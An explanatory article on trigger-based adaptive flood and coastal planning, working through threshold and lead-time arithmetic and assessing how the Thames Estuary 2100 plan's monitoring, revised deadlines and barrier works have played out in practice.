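# How flood and coastal plans built on monitored triggers have worked in practice

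## What is a trigger-based flood plan, and how can its record be judged?

A trigger-based flood plan is a long-term plan in which a public authority carries out some works now, lists larger works for later, and states in advance which observations will lead it to choose among them. Planners usually call this an adaptive plan. The observations are mostly routine measurements, such as sea level at a tide gauge or how many times a year a storm barrier has to close. Since about 2010, authorities in the Thames Estuary, the Netherlands and New Zealand have adopted such plans, and scientific advisers have proposed a similar monitoring system for New York City.

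The older way of planning is to set fixed dates for raising walls and replacing barriers. This works well when the hazard grows at a known rate, but the rate of sea-level rise is uncertain. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) uses Dutch scenarios in which the sea rises by between 35 and 85 cm by 2100. A sea wall that can cope with a 40 cm rise would still be adequate in 2100 at the low end of that range, but at the high end, if the rise were steady, the sea would pass 40 cm before half the period was over. Any date the authority sets for a new wall will therefore be badly wrong in many of the futures it has to take seriously.

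Building a flood wall too early wastes money. If a wall costs 100 million and public money can earn 3 per cent a year elsewhere, setting aside about 74 million today would pay for it in ten years. Building it ten years too early therefore wastes roughly 26 million. An early wall may also turn out to be the wrong size, and people who build houses behind it will expect the authority to keep defending them. Building too late leaves houses below the agreed standard of protection until the work is done, and a flood in that time can cost far more than the authority saved by waiting. The authority could avoid being late by building for the worst case at once, but it would then bear the cost of building too early if conditions turned out milder.

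An adaptive plan is meant to reduce both errors by timing the works according to how the sea changes. This requires people to keep measuring for decades and to act on the measurements, possibly long after the people who wrote the plan have retired.

### Working back from the point of failure

A planner designing such a scheme first identifies the threshold, which is the condition at which the present measures no longer meet their objective. Dutch researchers call this an adaptation tipping point. *Coastal hazards and climate change guidance* (Lawrence and Bell, 2024), the New Zealand government's manual for local councils, ties the threshold to a condition rather than a year. If a wall no longer meets its standard once the sea has risen 40 cm, the threshold is 40 cm, whether the sea reaches that level in 2060 or 2110.

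A pathway is one possible sequence of actions that could replace the present measures over time, with points at which the authority can switch to another sequence. Some choices rule out others. Haasnoot and colleagues use the example of the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that drains into the sea at low tide. As the sea rises, the government could let the lake rise too and heighten the dikes around it, or it could hold the lake at its present level and install large pumps. A higher lake would also store more fresh water for dry summers, so choosing the pumps rules out some of the measures against drought. This is a reason to draw the pathways before investing in any measure.

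Each action has its own lead time, the years needed to decide, fund, permit and build it. Adding sand to a beach has a short lead time, and the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* describes sand as something the Dutch can easily increase, reduce or put elsewhere. Moving a settlement inland or building a large structure takes far longer. For example, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the English flood authority has until 2040 to choose an option for the future of the Thames Barrier and until 2070 to put it in place.

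The latest safe moment for a decision is the date the threshold is expected to be reached, minus the lead time. The trigger is the agreed value or event that marks this moment. Lawrence and Bell want it to leave enough time for consulting residents, obtaining consents, design, funding and construction. They also warn that agreed values can change. For example, a community may agree to act once the sea floods its main road more than twice a year, then find regular flooding worse than it expected. They add that many commonly used triggers imply that some damage happens before anyone starts to adapt.

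The signal comes before the trigger, as an early warning that a decision is approaching. It is meant to get officials and residents talking about the next step while there is still time to think, and it does not oblige anyone to build anything.

Finally, the authority must choose what to measure. An indicator, or signpost in policy analysis, is a quantity that the authority monitors to see whether the plan still suits current conditions. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, separate indicators of the environment, such as sea level, from indicators of performance, such as flood damage. Sea level tends to give the earlier warning because fewer other factors affect it. Flood damage also depends on how much people have built in flood-prone areas, but it may persuade decision-makers more easily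 because it bears directly on what they are responsible for. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring several indicators together.

Triggers lead to decisions of very different scale. An operational trigger prompts a routine response, such as closing a barrier that night or adding sand to a beach that year. A strategic trigger prompts a rare and costly change of plan, such as replacing the barrier.

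### A wall that is good for 40 centimetres

An invented case shows how the pieces fit. A town has a wall that is adequate up to 40 cm of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 20 years from the decision to the finished work. While the builders and lawyers are busy, the sea keeps rising, so the town has to decide before 40 cm by the amount of rise it expects in those 20 years:

trigger = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time)

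At 8 mm a year, the sea rises 16 cm during the lead time, so the decision is due at 24 cm. At 10 mm a year, it rises 20 cm, so the decision is due at 20 cm.

| | 8 mm a year | 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rise during the 20-year lead time | 16 cm | 20 cm |
| Trigger | 24 cm | 20 cm |
| Decision due | year 30 | year 20 |
| Wall no longer adequate | year 50 | year 40 |

If the sea rises faster, it reaches the trigger sooner, but the town also needs a lower trigger because the sea will rise further between the decision and the new wall's opening. Suppose the town writes 24 cm into its plan, never revisits the figure, and the sea then rises at 10 mm a year. Even if everyone follows the plan, the council decides in year 24 and the new wall opens in year 44, by which time the old wall has been below the town's standard for four years.

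A change of rate partway through is even harder to handle. Suppose the sea has been rising at 8 mm a year and stands at 22 cm, with the decision due in two and a half years. If the rate now rises to 10 mm a year, the remaining 18 cm will last only 18 years, and the decision is already two years overdue at the same gauge reading. A faster rate also shortens the warning a signal gives. A signal set at 16 cm comes ten years before the decision is due at the slower rate, but only four years before at the faster one.

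An error in the rate is multiplied by the lead time, so it does most harm to strategic triggers, where the works are largest. If the town could do the job in 5 years, the two triggers would be 36 cm and 35 cm, and misjudging the rate would make little difference. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that waiting for a detectable signal may be too risky where a flood defence takes long to build and lateness would be very harmful, so the government may have to decide before the signal appears.

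The town therefore needs to recalculate its trigger from time to time as well as read its gauge. Many plans do this in a scheduled review, which takes place on a fixed date whatever the indicators show. Lawrence and Bell advise councils to hold a review when a trigger is reached or after a set period such as ten years. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell later whether a decision resulted from the trigger or from the scheduled review.

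### From army doctrine to sea walls

The method began as assumption-based planning, which RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. Army planners were trying to imagine doctrine up to thirty years ahead by extending current trends, an approach that looked unwise after the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the assumptions on which an existing plan rests. Planners list the important assumptions, ask which could fail within the period of the plan, and define signposts, which are events or values that clearly show an assumption is becoming more or less safe. They then work out how to protect the assumption and what to prepare in case it fails anyway. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of an outdoor dinner. A morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost, and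 the host who hears it can postpone the dinner or move it indoors.

Warren Walker and colleagues developed this in 2001 into adaptive policymaking, which attaches a trigger value to each signpost and a prepared response to each trigger. It gave planners little help with the order of later actions. Meanwhile, new climate scenarios had forced the Dutch government to revise its regulations and plans, and Dutch water researchers wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. They began to ask first how much change the existing system could withstand, and then when that much change might occur. In 2013, Haasnoot, Walker and colleagues combined the two lines of work as "dynamic adaptive policy pathways". Most later flood and coastal guidance draws on this version.

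Trigger-based planning has done well as an idea, but there is much less evidence of it in use. In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (2024), Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues examined 238 papers. They counted 18 that identified indicators to monitor and 13 that set values to trigger the next action, typically so that a computer model could generate pathways. Few pathways anywhere had been fully implemented. The researchers attribute this partly to planning laws built around fixed plans, officials' reluctance to create uncertainty for developers, and short political cycles. Their findings carry more weight because they helped to invent and promote the method.

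### Four tests

Dewar and colleagues, who originated this approach, argued that no short-term result can prove a planning method, and that even following one plan for many years proves little unless a competing plan runs beside it. Cities cannot make that comparison, because none has a counterpart with the same coast that follows a fixed schedule. Dewar and colleagues instead asked whether planners found the method useful, and by that measure they judged it a success. This standard is lenient, since planners may find an exercise useful even if it never changes a decision.

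There is something more modest that one can check, which is whether the mechanism works at all. Raso and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, derive their criteria by following information from the first observation through to the success of the policy, and try them out on a hypothetical flood plan for the Niger River. Following the same chain through a real plan gives four tests:

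1. Was the monitoring kept up?
2. Was a signal recognised?
3. Was a decision taken because of it?
4. Did works follow?

To pass the first test, the authority has to collect the indicators it promised, at the intervals it promised, and report them to people who can act. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* frames the practical question as who should monitor what, when and for whom. Lawrence and Bell list the usual reasons monitoring breaks down: staff leave, money goes to something more pressing, or nobody was given the task. They advise councils to assign the duty to a post rather than a particular person.

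A plan passes the second test only if somebody responsible for it has acknowledged the change in the data. It fails if they miss a real change or announce one that natural variation later reverses. A stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms but delays warnings.

The third test is the hardest to apply because it requires evidence that the trigger reading led to the decision. Governments also approve flood works after storms, before elections, and when a grant is about to lapse. To pass, a plan needs documents linking the reading to the decision, and some reason to think that a scheduled review would not have produced the same decision on the same date. A decision to keep the present course also counts if the authority reconsidered it when the trigger was reached and had good grounds for keeping it. Commissioning more research, as the Dutch first did in response to signs of faster sea-level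 rise, shows that the authority noticed the signal but does not advance the plan.

In the fourth test, "works" means physical changes, such as a higher wall, a wider river bed, or houses bought and removed. Large works take decades, so a project that is meeting its own milestones on time deserves credit for progress. However, a strategy document or a budget line does not yet count as a result.

Many plans are too young to be judged by the last two tests. In year 15 of the invented example, with the sea rising at 8 mm a year, the gauge reads 12 cm, and the town has taken no decision and built nothing. The plan doesn't require it to do either yet, but a town that had forgotten its plan would have the same record. The last two tests should therefore be marked "not yet due", because counting the quiet years as a success would reward neglect and counting them as a failure would penalise a town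 for not wasting money. Until they are due, only the first two tests can distinguish a careful town from a negligent one, and the second can do so only if the signal has had a chance to appear.

"Not yet due" needs checking too, because a council that has never recalculated its trigger may believe in good faith that it has years left when it has none. Strategic triggers fall due perhaps once in a working lifetime, so most of the completed cases available for study will involve operational ones. A crew's record of closing a storm barrier on time every winter is good evidence about how barrier crews perform, but much weaker evidence that a finance ministry will pay for a new barrier when tide gauge readings reach the trigger.

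## Was the monitoring of the Thames Estuary plan kept up, and what did it find?

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets out how to manage tidal flooding in London and along the lower Thames until the end of the century. It covers an area about 80 km long, which the Environment Agency's map shows running from Twickenham in west London to Southend-on-Sea and Sheerness on the coast. The agency wrote the plan with local partners, and the environment ministry approved it in 2012, when about 1.25 million people lived behind the tidal defences.

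The main danger is a storm tide, which occurs when low air pressure raises the North Sea at high tide. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river at Woolwich, can keep that water out of central London. Upstream of the barrier, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides, so the crew does not have to close the gates on every tide. The barrier does not protect the area downstream, where walls, embankments and smaller barriers have to withstand the storm tide.

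The original plan assumed that the sea would rise 90 cm by 2100 but allowed for as much as 2.7 m. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the report of the plan's 10-year monitoring review, lists the four deadlines the plan set. The agency and its partners were to raise the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier by 2040 and those upstream by 2065. They were to upgrade or replace the barrier and raise the downstream defences again by 2070, then raise the upstream defences again by 2100. The agency keeps the heights fixed and revises only the dates by which the defences must reach them.

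On the Thames, analysts combine projections of future sea level with an estimate of present water levels to work out when the existing defences will fall short, and they set the deadline for action accordingly. No tide gauge reading by itself commits anyone to a new barrier or a higher wall, unlike in the previous section's invented town, where the council acted once the sea reached a set mark. A better estimate of present levels can therefore move a deadline even if the sea is rising exactly as expected. The measurements affect the plan through scheduled reviews. The agency reviews its monitoring every five years, and every ten years it also recalculates costs and benefits, consults the public and updates the whole plan.

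### Ten indicators of unequal weight

The agency monitors ten indicators, which it divides into 27 sub-indicators. It uses them for quite different purposes:

| Indicator | What the agency uses it for |
|---|---|
| Sea level | Flood models and dates for raising defences |
| Extreme water levels | Flood models and dates for raising defences |
| River flows | Flood models and dates for raising defences |
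| Condition of flood defences | Checking progress; planning repairs and upgrades |
| Thames Barrier operations | Checking progress; dates for raising defences upstream |
| People, property, infrastructure and policy | Choosing the flood policy for each part of the estuary |
| Erosion and deposition | Planning inspections and upgrades |
| Habitat | Deciding how much new habitat to create |
| Social, cultural and commercial value | Assessing the plan's wider benefits |
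| Public and institutional attitudes | Learning how to work with partners and residents |

Sea level has the most influence, because it is used to calculate every major deadline. Barrier operations come closest to having the kind of thresholds described in the previous section. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, so that engineers have time to maintain the gates. It also needs forecasters to predict every high tide to within 20 cm by 2040, because crews who cannot trust a forecast close the gates as a precaution. If the forecasts fall short, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls earlier. The 2016 review found that forecasts were not yet accurate enough, but by 2021 almost all of them were.

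Defence condition also has a numerical target, but it is an operational trigger because missing the target leads to repairs. Growth in population or property could change the flood policy for one of the plan's 23 areas. The law requires the agency to replace protected marsh and mudflat lost because of its defences, so a change in the habitat indicator alters how much new habitat the agency must create.

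The last two indicators mostly inform the plan. The 2021 review counted 380 pubs, 66 theatres and 14 night clubs in the area. These figures may help a council redesign its riverside, but they would not bring forward a new barrier. The role of erosion is less clear, because the agency lists it among the inputs to its programme of upgrades but, in the same report, puts the erosion results among the "wider findings" that have no direct effect on the plan's recommendations.

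### The timetable slipped by about a year

The Environment Agency published the results of the first monitoring review in 2016. The review's non-technical summary, now online as the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), concluded that the estuary was changing broadly as the plan had predicted and that its dates and policies could stay the same. The agency scheduled the next review for 2020, published the findings on 1 February 2021 and promised an updated plan in 2022.

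It missed that date. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2022), a notice from November 2022, gave late spring 2023 as the date for the update. The agency published its response to the public consultation (Environment Agency, 2023) on 14 April 2023 and the new plan's web pages five days later. It then announced in a press release that the estuary remained "on the right pathway".

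The Environment Agency had planned the third monitoring review for 2025, and added a non-technical summary of it to its collection page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), on 6 August 2026. The figures below for sea level, defences and population come from the first two reviews.

A delay of a few months to a year does little harm to a plan with deadlines decades away, and the pandemic caused some of the disruption. The gap between taking measurements and revising the plan is longer. The sea-level and population data in the 2021 review ended in 2018, and the agency did not issue the updated plan until 2023. At the recent rate, the sea would have risen about 1.8 cm in those five years, which is tolerable for a plan that expects 90 cm, as long as the rate does not jump. Damage to a wall has to be found sooner than that, but inspectors check the walls regularly between reviews.

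### Sea level at Southend

For the 10-year review, researchers at the University of Southampton analysed the tide gauge records and separated the long-term rise in sea level from weather and natural tidal cycles. They found that the sea at Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, rose about 15 cm relative to the land between 1911 and 2018, or 1.4 mm a year on average. Between 1990 and 2018 the average was 3.6 mm a year, which amounts to about 10 cm, or roughly two-thirds of the total rise.

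The 2016 review gave a higher rate for Southend, 4.5 mm a year, but the rise has not necessarily slowed since then. That figure covers only 1999 to 2014, and natural variation can shift a fifteen-year average a good deal. The conservation charity ZSL gives 5 mm a year since 1993 for the river around Tower Bridge. All three figures can be correct, because they describe different periods or places. To find out whether the rise sped up between reviews, the agency would have to apply the same method to the same gauge over periods of equal length.

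In its 2016 review, the agency found that the measured rate was slightly above the plan's projection but within the expected bounds. In its 2021 review, it found the rate similar to that projection and comparable to the highest scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, which it had decided to use for the update. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) concluded from this that the 2070 date for replacing the barrier did not need to change.

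The match so far covers only the early, flatter part of the projected curve, so it is weak evidence about the later decades that matter most for the barrier. In the highest scenario, the sea at Southend rises 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. If 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, the sea would have to rise by an average of nearly 13 mm a year to cover the other 105 cm, more than three times the recent rate. The Environment Agency warned in the review that it could not assume the match would last, because global emissions or changes in the Antarctic ice could alter the rate.

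The river data were less clear. In 2016 the agency found no trend in the highest flows. In 2021 it reported that 93 per cent of the flows it had analysed had risen over 30 years, but it could not rule out natural variation as the cause. The increases that looked persistent were mostly in low flows, such as those in summer, which do not directly affect flood risk. The agency also found no statistically significant increase in barrier closures. However, officials have since told ministers that the gates are being used more often than anticipated, according to a Financial Times story summarised by The Greenwich Wire (2026).

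### The defences fell below their target

Inspectors grade each of more than 3,000 fixed walls and embankments by eye, from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor). In the 2021 review, 97.5 per cent met or exceeded their required condition, down from 98.6 per cent at the time of the previous review and below the target of 98 per cent.

The shortfall of half a percentage point is small. It amounts to about 15 of the 3,000 defences, and a wall below its required grade will not necessarily fail in a flood. The decline matters more, because the agency thought it might mean that the defences were wearing out faster than the maintenance programme had assumed. The agency blamed both ageing and climate change. Its research in 2020 had found the same problem across the country.

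The percentages may not be fully comparable. The Environment Agency's 2016 summary reported that 98 per cent of about 3,800 assets were in "fair or good condition", against a target of 97 per cent. By 2021 the agency was counting only fixed defences, measuring each against its own required grade, and had raised the target to 98 per cent. However, the 2016 summary also gave a figure of 99 per cent for 2014, so the decline had begun before the later report appeared, and the change of definition is unlikely to explain all of it.

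The agency cannot always get a wall repaired when it finds one in poor condition. It maintains only 12 per cent of the fixed defences by number, or 39 per cent by length, and landowners and other organisations look after the rest. In and around London, an Act of 1879 allows the agency to bring a neglected defence up to standard and recover the cost from its owner. Elsewhere in the estuary, it has no express power to force an owner to do the work.

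The outside experts and officials who advise on the plan have written to the environment secretary about this problem. They asked for a review of how best to maintain and fund third-party defences, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. The Environment Agency maintained its own defences through a ten-year programme of refurbishment and replacement, which it completed in March 2025. This work was part of the existing plan and did not require a switch to another pathway.

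### More homes, and more expensive ones

The agency also compared the number of people and buildings in the area with the figures in the original plan:

| | Original plan (2009 data) | 5-year review (2014 data) | 10-year review (2018 data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1.25 million | 1.34 million | 1.42 million |
| Homes | 500,000 | 551,000 | 586,000 |
| Value of homes | £200 billion | £275 billion | £321 billion |
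| Commercial properties | 40,000 | 40,500 | 55,640 |

The population grew by 14 per cent and the number of homes by 17 per cent, while the total value of homes rose by 61 per cent. Dividing total value by the number of homes gives an average of £400,000 in the original plan and about £548,000 in the 2021 review, an increase of 37 per cent. More than half of the growth in property value at risk therefore came from rising prices, which strengthen the financial case for flood defences without putting more people in danger.

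Commercial property jumped between 2014 and 2018 mostly because the agency obtained better data, which classed many previously unclassified buildings as commercial. The figures therefore cannot show how many new shops and offices developers built in those four years.

The agency judged the increase in people and homes to be in line with the plan. But as the review describes it, the plan assumed only that the numbers would rise. Growth of either 5 per cent or 50 per cent would have fitted that assumption, so the indicator could not give much warning. In the update, the agency could still reconsider areas with major infrastructure under construction, such as the Silvertown road tunnel, but it would have to judge each case without an agreed trigger.

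### What the agency did not measure

The first review had several gaps. The agency had no data on waves, although wave height helps determine how high a wall must be. It could not accurately measure the area of marsh and mudflat between high and low tide. It developed a method for the ninth indicator, which then concerned land-use planning, but had no results. It relied on a national survey for public attitudes and acknowledged that people in the estuary might hold different views.

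None of these gaps changed the plan. The agency reasoned that the safety margin on the walls already allowed for waves, and that residents' awareness had probably stayed the same because the estuary had not had a serious flood. Both arguments are plausible, but they led the agency to the same decision that reassuring data would have. This is a risky habit because the plan depends on detecting change, and the risk is larger for waves than for public attitudes.

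By 2021 the agency had filled some of the gaps. Aerial surveys showed that saltmarsh grew by 6 per cent from 2012 to 2018, and the whole area between the tides by 2.5 per cent. The agency still planned to create replacement habitat, because the gains might be temporary. The Environment Agency's account of the update also records a correction to the projected habitat loss by 2105, from 1,200 hectares to 598. This revision came from checking the original modelling, not from observations that the marshes were doing better than expected. Waves remained a weak point, since the agency was studying how much to allow for them but reported no measurements.

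The agency had planned to interview about 300 residents face to face to set a baseline for later surveys of public attitudes, but the pandemic forced it to cancel. It ran an online survey instead, but too few people replied for the results to represent the estuary, so nearly a decade after the plan's approval it still had no reliable measure of what residents thought. It again used national figures, which suggested that awareness had fallen slightly: 39 per cent of respondents in 2019 thought their property was definitely or possibly at risk of flooding, compared with 45 per cent in 2014.

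Other comparisons fail because the agency or its partners changed what they counted. The ninth indicator changed from land-use planning to social, cultural and commercial value between the two reviews, so there were no earlier counts of theatres and pubs to compare with the new ones. Passenger journeys on the river rose from 1.57 million in 2000/2001 to 10.01 million in 2017/2018, but part of the increase came from better counting and from including the Woolwich Ferry. Improving a counting method starts a new data series unless the old and new methods overlap for a few years.

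The results are also hard for outsiders to follow, because the agency released the technical report with the 27 sub-indicators only on request. For example, in 2016 the agency reported no discernible trend in the highest water levels. Its main published report in 2021 has a chapter on mean sea level and extreme water levels, but the only observed changes described there are in mean sea level. Yet in the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the researchers who did the analysis said that faster sea-level rise was causing more extreme water levels. The two findings may be compatible, since high water can become more frequent without a clear trend in the highest level of each year, but checking this would require the technical report.

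## What moved the Thames deadlines, and has the work followed?

When the Environment Agency updated the Thames plan in April 2023, it brought forward two deadlines. The walls and embankments upstream of the Thames Barrier must now be raised by 2050 instead of 2065, and the agency must decide by 2040 instead of 2050 how to upgrade or replace the barrier. The agency moved the first date mainly because it projected that the barrier would close too often, and the second because it concluded that planning a replacement would take longer than it had assumed. No gauge reading or closure count required either change.

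### Why the limit is 50 closures a year

The Environment Agency set its limit at an average of 50 closures a year because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates, and the maintenance will take longer as the barrier ages. A year has about 705 high tides, so 50 closures would mean closing the barrier for roughly one tide in fourteen. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* adds that frequent closures would harm water quality upstream and cause problems for ships.

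The agency expects the gates at Woolwich to be high enough to hold back storm tides until about 2070. The barrier could reach its closure limit well before then, because as the sea rises, ordinary high tides will start to threaten the river walls upstream, in places such as Chelsea, and the crew will have to close the gates more often. If landowners raise those walls, the crew can leave the gates open on more tides, and the barrier will take longer to reach the limit.

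The crew has closed the barrier far less often than the limit allows. According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a copy of a Guardian article, there were 4 closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. Half of these 188 closures came in three seasons: 24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14.

Most of the closures in 2013–14 were for river flooding. After heavy rain, the crew can shut the gates at low tide to keep the sea out, which leaves more room for river water. According to the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page*, the barrier was originally designed to deal with tides as far up as Teddington Weir, and over the last few decades the agency also began using it to reduce river floods above the weir.

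The 2013–14 season did not breach the limit, because the limit applies to an average over many years. The average for the 2010s was 7.4 closures a year, or fewer than three without 2013–14. Such uneven counts make it hard to tell a slow upward trend from a few wet or stormy winters, so it is unsurprising that the 2021 review found no statistically significant increase.

### How a simulation brought the date forward

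The past record is a poor guide to future closures because their number will not increase in proportion to sea level. Suppose, for illustration, that the heights of high tides follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 cm, and that the highest 1 per cent require a closure, which makes 7 closures a year. If the sea rises by 25 cm, the number goes up to about 24. Another 25 cm takes it to about 65, because tides of much more common heights now pass the same limit. Raising the upstream walls by 50 cm would bring the number back to 7.

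Until the 2023 update, the agency estimated when closures would reach the limit using only the projected average height of spring tides, the highest tides of each fortnight. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes the replacement that the agency and the University of Southampton developed in 2021 and 2022. The replacement is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many possible futures and counts the closures in each. These futures can differ in tides, storm surges, river flows and forecast accuracy. The results give planners an average number of closures and a range around it.

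*Rapid acceleration in the number of closures of storm surge barriers* (Haigh, D'Arcy, Brand and colleagues, 2024) checked the method against 42 years of closures on the Thames and 38 years at the Eastern Scheldt barrier in the Netherlands. The method accurately reproduced the past statistics at both. It projected that closures would accelerate quickly, mainly because of sea-level rise, with a strong influence from a slow cycle in the tides. The check is reassuring, but it covers a period in which the Thames crew rarely closed the gates more than ten times a season, and nobody can yet test the method on a sea half a metre higher.

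Brand and Haigh credit the tool with moving the upstream deadline from 2065 to 2050. They developed it, so they may overstate its influence a little. In early 2021, before they built the tool, the agency had already written that it might have to raise the upstream defences sooner. It had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise, and a new analysis had put current spring tides higher than the original plan assumed. The tool probably had more influence on how far the deadline moved than on the decision to move it, partly because it took account of years when the tidal cycle is at its peak.

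The other changes had different causes:

| Task | 2012 plan | 2023 plan | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 | More closures projected |
| Choose the barrier option | 2050 | 2040 | More time for planning and approval |
| Have the barrier option working | 2070 | 2070 | No change |
| Raise downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 | No change, but planning time raised from 5 years to 10–15 |

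The agency still expects to need the new or upgraded barrier in 2070, but it now allows 30 years instead of 20 between the decision and the finished work. The decision is therefore due ten years sooner, even without faster sea level rise.

The 2021 review suggested that the first downstream deadline might move later than 2040, because the new analysis put present storm tides lower than the original plan had. According to its list of the 2023 changes, the agency kept the 2040 date and lengthened the planning period. If planning began in 2023 and takes 10 to 15 years, it will end between 2033 and 2038, leaving two to seven years to raise the walls.

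The agency therefore moved the upstream deadline because of a projection and a scheduled review, without waiting for closures to cross a limit. The Thames plan fails a strict reading of the third test. But waiting for the average to reach 50 would have been a bad policy, because the agency would have begun raising many kilometres of wall when the barrier was already closing too often, and closures would have kept increasing during the works.

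But projections are easier to dispute than a count of closures that have already happened. A landowner who doesn't want to pay for a higher wall can question the sea-level scenario, the assumed accuracy of the forecasts or the agency's choice of 50 as the limit.

### A new barrier by 2050 or 2060?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the agency thought London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Other publications summarised the story differently. The Greenwich Wire says the officials told ministers that London might need one, while Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, writes that they told the newspaper. The IET, a professional body for engineers, reports more firmly that London will need the replacement by then.

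These dates come from the officials. The agency had published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review earlier the same month, but neither The Greenwich Wire nor Rosanes attributes the dates to the summary. The agency's published deadline was still 2070. In the statement The Greenwich Wire quotes, Caroline Douglass, the agency's director for flood risk, said the agency was "actively assessing options", including an upgrade or a replacement, but gave no date.

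The earlier dates matter because a barrier takes so long to plan and build. The Greenwich Wire says up to 30 years, and GIZ (2024), the German development agency, puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years. The flood that prompted the present barrier came in 1953. Officials chose the site in the late 1960s, construction started in 1974, and the barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood.

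| Year London needs the new barrier | Decision due if it takes 20 years | Decision due if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |

If the work takes 30 years, the government has to decide between 2020 and 2030 to have a barrier ready between 2050 and 2060, and the start of that decision period has already passed. The plan's decision date of 2040 would be early enough if London could wait until 2060 and the work took only 20 years, but the agency moved the date to 2040 because it no longer thought 20 years was enough. If the 30 years covers only construction, the government has to decide even earlier to allow time to choose a site and obtain consents.

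The agency's preparations also assume the later date. It wants to secure the land for a new barrier by 2050, but a barrier that had to be working by then would need its site many years earlier. In December 2025 the agency published maps of two areas where the barrier might go, one of 4 square kilometres around Long Reach, near the Dartford crossing, and one of 7 square kilometres around Gravesend Reach, further downstream.

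Officials say the crew has used the gates more than anybody anticipated, and that this is wearing out the barrier. The closure record supports this only in part. Rosanes counts more than 221 closures since 1982, or about five a year. The Greenwich Wire reports that the barrier was originally expected to close a few times a year, so the average is not far above that. However, a few very busy seasons may do more damage than the average suggests, because they leave little time for repairs. Officials may also have evidence about the barrier's condition that closure counts don't show.

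The Financial Times also reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, a tenfold increase in under a decade. Haigh gave a similar warning in the Guardian article, saying that the barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if the agency kept closing it for river floods. He was fairly confident that the agency could keep the barrier until 2050 or 2060 if it stopped those closures, improved its forecasts and at some point raised London's defences.

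Haigh's more hopeful dates match those officials now give, and they are earlier than 2070 even though they assume the agency does everything it has planned. He was describing how long he felt confident the barrier would last, so he did not rule out 2070. But Haigh, who helped build the agency's projection tool, was evidently less sure of that date than the agency was in its published plan.

### Three jobs that would help the barrier last

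The plan includes all three of Haigh's conditions. Forecasting has gone best. It was already close to its target by 2021, and the agency intends to improve it further by 2030.

The Environment Agency has made slower progress with river flooding. Its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* commits the agency to stop using the Thames Barrier for smaller river floods from 2035 and to have other protection in place for west London by then. In October 2026, its *West London Communities project* still described this work as an early-stage study. The agency received the flood modelling from its consultants in March 2025 and hoped to share it that July, but delayed doing so until the autumn. In 2026 it also postponed its public consultation until the autumn, because the material was late and it did not want to start during the August holidays.

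Delays of a few months matter because the agency was still investigating what types of protection might suit each community, with nine years left to choose, fund and build them. The change will also be unpopular, because without these closures river floods will reach higher levels in places such as Richmond, Twickenham and Kingston. People there will face more risk so that the barrier stays reliable for everyone else. If they persuade a future government to keep closing the gates for them, the barrier will reach its limit sooner.

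The third job is to raise the upstream defences, some of them by about 50 cm. The agency cannot do most of this itself, because the 12 per cent of fixed defences it maintains are mostly downstream of the barrier. So when it brought the deadline forward by 15 years, it was mainly setting a new deadline for riverside landowners. According to Rosanes, some people in the agency doubt that the work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to be involved.

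The agency's main method is to raise the walls as the riverside is redeveloped. By 2030, councils are supposed to write strategies for this, and the agency, councils and owners are to produce a joint plan for raising the defences. This should save money, since a developer who is already rebuilding a riverbank can make the wall higher at little extra cost. But it makes flood protection depend on the property market. Water will come over the lowest stretch of a wall, so a street of new flats with high defences can still flood if the owner of the old wharf next door has not raised theirs.

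The agency could use the Act of 1879 to recover the cost of repairs from such an owner. But using it to repair a crumbling wall is much less contentious than using it to charge hundreds of owners for another half a metre of height. In 2023 the agency promised to set out by 2025 what owners were legally responsible for and how they could raise their defences. It is unclear whether the agency has finished that work.

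### Repairs done, funding not agreed

The largest work to come out of the plan so far is TEAM2100, a ten-year repair programme that ended in March 2025. The Environment Agency ran it with two engineering companies, Jacobs and Balfour Beatty, and it was worth more than £450 million. The agency lists projects such as repairing old retaining walls in Deptford and the sea defences on Canvey Island, and replacing worn tracks on the barrier's 61-metre gates. It reports that the programme gave better protection to more than 34,000 homes and exceeded its original target.

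This work counts towards the fourth test. The agency and its partners also created new marsh and mudflat at two sites, enough to replace the 58 hectares they expected to lose by 2025. But all of this was in the plan from the start, and the repairs were easier than raising the whole system for a higher sea, which comes later and costs far more.

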